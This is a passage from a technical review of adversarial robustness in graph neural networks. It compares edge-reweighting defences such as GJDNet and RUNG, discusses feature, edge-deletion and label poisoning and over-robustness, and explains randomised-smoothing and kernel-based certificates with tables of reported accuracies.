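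Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GJDNet*, measured how similar linked nodes were before and after Min-Max, a global edge attack. They found that the attack added edges between dissimilar nodes on homophilic graphs and between similar nodes on heterophilic graphs. On a heterophilic graph, Jaccard GCN's similarity filter would therefore remove genuine edges and keep the false ones.

Their accuracy figures fit this account. The table shows accuracy in per cent with no attack and with a 25% attack budget. The paper does not specify whether the attack is evasion or poisoning.

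| Graph | Homophily | GCN | Jaccard GCN | GJDNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.83 | 83.3 → 73.9 | 83.7 → 74.2 | 85.6 → 77.7 |
| Actor | 0.24 | 26.1 → 25.0 | 28.2 → 26.0 | 33.4 → 28.6 |
| Wisconsin | 0.16 | 40.5 → 36.5 | 47.5 → 41.1 | 61.4 → 57.2 |
| Cornell | 0.11 | 34.2 → 30.1 | 43.5 → 34.9 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Texas | 0.06 | 46.4 → 41.6 | 55.0 → 44.9 | 66.7 → 60.5 |

Jaccard GCN and the GCN lose about the same number of points on Cora. On the four heterophilic graphs, Jaccard GCN loses 1.6 to 2.1 times as many points as the GCN but still scores higher.

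GJDNet looks for neighbours that are unusual for a particular node. It projects the features into three smaller spaces and computes the similarity of each linked pair in each space. It then drops neighbours whose similarity is far above or below what is typical around that node. In practice the test is lenient. On Cornell the best tolerance was 0.9, on a similarity scale from −1 to 1, so a neighbour can be dropped for being too similar only where the typical similarity is below 0.1. GJDNet also skips the test at nodes with few links. The best cut-off was seven links on Cora, where the average node has about four, and six on Cornell, where the average is about three.

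The comparison omits an important baseline, an MLP. Because an MLP ignores edges, it may outperform every GNN in the table when the edges are mostly misleading.

Models built for naturally heterophilic graphs can also help on homophilic ones, because attacks on homophilic graphs add heterophilic edges. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that, in the best case, such models performed 40% better under attack than standard ones.

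### Uninformative or altered features

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) uses random graphs with two classes. Two nodes have a 0.63% chance of being linked if they share a class and 0.15% if they do not, which gives about the same mix of same-class and cross-class edges as in Cora. Each node has 21 features, scattered around its class's mean with a standard deviation of 1. The two class means are a distance $K$ apart, and increasing $K$ makes the features more informative.

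At $K = 1$, the best possible classifier is right 68.4% of the time using the features alone and 91.7% using the edges too. The edges are therefore valuable, but the features hardly help to identify false ones. The squared distance between two nodes averages 42 if they share a class and 43 if they do not, with a standard deviation of about 13. Comparing trained outputs, as RUNG does, works better than comparing raw features, but even along the line between the two class means, nodes of different classes differ by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A threshold strict enough to remove most false edges would also remove most genuine ones.

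An attacker who can change features can disguise a false neighbour or alter the target node's own features. Altering the target's features moves RUNG's starting point, so RUNG may prune the genuine neighbours. The Soft Medoid was also less robust than the GCN to feature changes in the 2020 certificates, which cover evasion attacks.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on poisoned features. It gives guarantees for several undefended GNNs against small changes to the features before training. When the attacker could alter every labelled node, all the GNNs had higher guaranteed accuracy than an MLP, because averaging over neighbours dilutes small changes. When the attacker could alter 10% of the unlabelled nodes, the MLP was unaffected, since it never trains on them.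 Nearly all the GNNs still had higher guaranteed accuracy than the MLP on a two-class part of Cora ML, but only for changes of up to about 0.1. On random graphs, more links improved a GCN's guarantee against changes below 0.05 but weakened it against larger ones.

Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, proposes GCORN, a GCN designed to resist attacks on features. Training keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal, so they hardly stretch a vector, and a small change to the features cannot grow much as it passes through them. This constraint limits the effect of the trained weights but does not identify false neighbours.

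### Low-degree nodes and convincing false neighbours

If a node has one genuine neighbour at 1 and the attacker adds one at 9, both the median and the Soft Median give 5, because with only two values neither is an outlier. RUNG returns about 1 if its MLP gives 1 for the node, but if the MLP gives 5, both neighbours are beyond the threshold and the estimate stays at 5. Cases like this are common, since the average node in the version of Cora that Cui and colleagues used has only about four links. GJDNet has the same difficulty and skips such nodes, because a typical similarity computed from only two or three neighbours means little.

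The harm a false edge does also depends on which neighbour the attacker picks. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues ran an evasion attack on Cora ML that links the target to nodes of another class whose features are most similar to its own. These edges would be the hardest for a similarity test to detect, yet most of a GCN's predictions did not change even when the attack added several times as many edges as the target originally had. For nodes with a single link, the median prediction withstood more than ten added edges.

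A false neighbour with features similar enough to pass as real therefore usually does little damage, because it barely changes the average. Nodes near a decision boundary are the exception, since a small change can flip their predicted class, and an attacker with a global budget can seek them out.

### Deleted edges

Reweighting can reduce the influence of an edge that exists, but it cannot bring back one that the attacker has deleted. The random graphs of Gosch, Sturm and colleagues show how much a deletion costs. If we ignore the tiny contribution of absent links, the best possible classifier computes the log-odds of a node's class as

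$$2\,\mu\cdot x + (s-d)\ln\frac{p}{q},$$

where $x$ holds the node's features, $\mu$ is the mean for its class and $-\mu$ the mean for the other class. The node has $s$ neighbours in its own class and $d$ in the other, and $p$ and $q$ are the two link probabilities. With the values above, $\ln(p/q)$ is about 1.44. Deleting a link to the node's own class therefore does as much damage as adding one to the other class, and Gosch, Sturm and colleagues prove that no change of a single edge does more.

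An attacker eventually runs out of edges to delete. The classifier can still use a node's features after all its links are gone. If the features are typical of the class, they contribute $K^2/2$ to the log-odds, about as much as a third of an edge at $K = 1$ and three edges at $K = 3$. RUNG likewise relies on its MLP when a node loses all its links. The worst case is a selective attack that deletes the helpful links and leaves only the misleading ones.

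A defence can compensate for deleted edges only by adding edges, for example with the graph diffusion that Geisler and colleagues combined with the Soft Median. Such methods derive the new edges from those that remain, so they also get worse as the attacker deletes more. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues tested deletions separately.

### Poisoned labels

An attacker who flips training labels can leave every edge and feature unchanged. None of the edge defences checks for flipped labels, and random-propagation GRAND may make the damage worse, since its consistency loss reinforces whatever the model already predicts.

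One flipped label can do serious damage. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, cite an attack in which a single flip lowered a GCN's accuracy by more than 17% on a small version of Cora ML. They also calculated the worst case exactly for several models trained on a two-class part of Cora ML with 20 labels. The table shows the percentage of predictions that stay the same under the most damaging choice of flips (poisoning):

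| Model | One flip | Two flips | Three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 |
| SGC, a GCN without the nonlinearity | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 45.6 |
| MLP | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 |

The MLP is the least robust model under label poisoning because it cannot use a node's neighbours to correct what it learned from a false label. Falling back on an MLP is safe against false edges, but it could make RUNG weaker against flipped labels, though RUNG's MLP trains through the aggregation layers and might behave differently. RUNG's published tests do not include flipped labels.

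Sabanayagam and colleagues also found that denser graphs and higher homophily improved robustness up to moderate numbers of label flips. *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily* (2024) reports that high homophily reduces the harm from random label errors. Heterophilic graphs are therefore harder to defend against false labels as well as false edges.

### When an attack changes the true class

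Large attack budgets raise a different problem. If a node has three links and an attacker replaces them all, it is not obvious that the original class is still the right answer. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the evidence has come to favour another class. On their random graphs they can check this, because they know the best possible classifier. They added links to the other class after training (evasion) and counted how often that classifier changed its answer. The table gives all results in per cent:

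| $K$ | Best accuracy, features only | One edge | Three edges | As many as the node's degree | Two more than its degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

At $K = 1$, three edges are enough to change the most likely class of almost half the nodes. With a budget equal to the node's degree and $K = 0.5$, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Combining the GCN with label propagation reduced this to 20.9%, because the model could then use the neighbours' classes. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the GCN's share of over-robustness was 11.4%.

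In an evasion attack on Cora ML, RUNG kept 69.3% accuracy when the attacker could change twice as many edges as the target had. Some of those correct predictions might be over-robust by the standard of Gosch, Sturm and colleagues. An MLP would be even more over-robust because it ignores edges entirely.

This conclusion depends on what the edges mean. A paper's topic does not change because someone adds false citations to it. Even in the random graphs, each node receives its class before its links, and the attack does not alter that class. It changes only what an ideal observer who trusted every edge would conclude. An observer who suspects an attack could reasonably keep the original answer, as a defence should. But over-robustness is a real error when the links reflect the node's own behaviour. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an honest social media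 account. A detector that ignored the account's new connections would miss the takeover.

This problem affects rankings of models less. On the random graphs, the models ranked in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the measure accounted for changes of class, but under weak attacks the order sometimes differed. RUNG's lead over other defences under adaptive attack is therefore probably sound, even if its accuracy at the largest budgets is hard to interpret.

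### Randomised smoothing: a guarantee against evasion

Geisler and colleagues computed their 2020 certificates using randomised smoothing. The evaluator runs the trained model on many randomly altered copies of the graph, takes the most common answer and proves how many edge changes can be made without altering that answer.

The proof uses the fact that the attacked graph and the clean one often produce the same random copies. Suppose each existing edge disappears with a probability of 60% and each absent edge appears with a probability of 0.1%. If the attacker adds one edge, it is missing from 60% of the copies of the attacked graph. Copies without that edge are just as typical of the clean graph, where 99.9% of copies lack it. If a share $p$ of the clean copies gives the winning class, then in the worst case the attacked graph still gives that class a share of

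$$p\cdot\frac{0.6}{0.999}$$

for any $p$ up to 0.999. This is more than half, and so the prediction is safe, if $p$ is above 83.3%.

The requirement rises steeply for further additions. The same reasoning gives these minimum vote shares:

| Attack | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|
| One deleted edge | 70.0% |
| Five deleted edges | 96.1% |
| Ten deleted edges | 99.7% |
| One added edge | 83.3% |
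| Two added edges | 99.86% |

A prediction needs a larger majority to be guaranteed against two added edges than against ten deleted ones. This helps explain why the certificates for the Soft Medoid covered almost five deletions per node on average but less than one addition.

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) introduced certificates that account for how few edges a graph has. If every pair of nodes in Cora had the same 1% chance of changing, each random copy of the graph would gain about 37,000 false edges, far more than the 5,429 real ones. The method avoids this by using separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges. The calculation is also fast because its running time does not depend on the size of the graph.

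The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the evaluator estimates the vote share from a sample. It also requires the trained parameters to stay fixed, so it does not cover poisoning.

### Certificates against poisoning

A poisoning certificate has to account for every model that could result from training on altered data. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues make this manageable by considering infinitely wide networks. With a suitable loss, training such a network is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a much simpler kind of classifier. Its prediction for node $t$ is the sign of

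$$\sum_{i} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes, $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight found in training. $Q_{ti}$, the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly training on node $i$ affects the prediction for node $t$. It depends on the architecture, the graph and the features.

Finding the worst attack then becomes an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. If even the worst attack leaves the sign unchanged, the prediction is safe. An attacker who alters features also changes $Q$, so the method uses upper and lower limits for each entry of $Q$. Its guarantees are valid but can be too cautious, especially against large changes. Flipping labels does not change $Q$, so Sabanayagam and colleagues could calculate the exact worst case. If their method finds that a prediction is not safe, a successful attack exists.

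Both certificates cover GCN, SGC, APPNP, GraphSAGE, GIN (a GNN that sums the features of each node's neighbours), two GCNs with skip connections and the MLP. Neither certifies against changes to edges. For networks of finite width, the guarantees hold only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough. The calculation becomes much harder as the number of labels grows. For the label certificate, Sabanayagam and colleagues put the practical limit at graphs the size of Cora ML or Citeseer.

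*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote among many models, which works for edges too. The edges are divided into $k$ groups, and one GNN is trained on each. The features of an edge's two nodes determine its group, so adding or deleting one edge affects only one model. Suppose 500 of 800 models vote for the winning class and 199 for the runner-up. Even if 150 edge changes each move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, the winner still leads 350 to 349 and the prediction does not change.

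The difficulty is that each model receives very few edges, only about 10 of the 7,981 when Cora ML is split into 800 groups. Gosch, Chen and colleagues therefore have each model predict the classes first, then add artificial edges between nodes that probably share a class. This raised the vote's accuracy on the clean graph to about 76%, compared with 74.0% for an MLP, which uses no edges, and 85.1% for an ordinary APPNP. A guarantee against edge changes is useful only above the MLP's accuracy, so there are only about two points to gain. The certified budgets are large because each model uses hardly any of the real edges.

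The same method works better against false labels, where the MLP is not a safe alternative. With 80 groups on Cora ML, each model has about ten labels and adds its most confident predictions to them. The vote reached roughly 80% accuracy and can in principle withstand up to 40 flipped labels. The method was much less successful against false labels and false edges together. On the smaller graphs it could use only about ten groups and guaranteed hardly any predictions against even one change. Adding edges between nodes of the same class also assumes homophily, so the method does not suit heterophilic graphs.

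*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also uses a vote and covers arbitrary changes to nodes, features and edges. But according to Gosch, Chen and colleagues, its guaranteed accuracy against edge changes is lower than an MLP's accuracy, which makes that part of the guarantee worthless in practice.

None of these works certifies either GRAND model or RUNG. Smoothing and voting work with any GNN, including these three, but the guarantee would cover the vote's prediction, not the original model's. The kernel method would need a new derivation for each architecture. Its guarantees for APPNP, the closest model it covers, do not carry over to RUNG because APPNP lacks RUNG's feature-dependent edge weights.

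### Why a breakdown point is not a certificate

The Soft Median's breakdown point of one half means only that a minority of false neighbours cannot move its output arbitrarily far. A certificate has to prove that the predicted class stays the same, which depends on where the decision boundary lies.

In the running example, the honest neighbours range from 0.8 to 1.2, and three false ones at 9 move the plain median from 1.0 to 1.15. If the boundary between two classes is at 1.1, the prediction changes, although the false neighbours are still a minority. If the boundary is at 1.3, no minority of false neighbours can change the prediction, because the median stays within the honest range. This guarantee would cover only one aggregation step with one feature. Extending it to a whole network would require limits on how far every neighbour's representation can move in every layer and, for poisoning,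 on how much the attack can change the trained weights.
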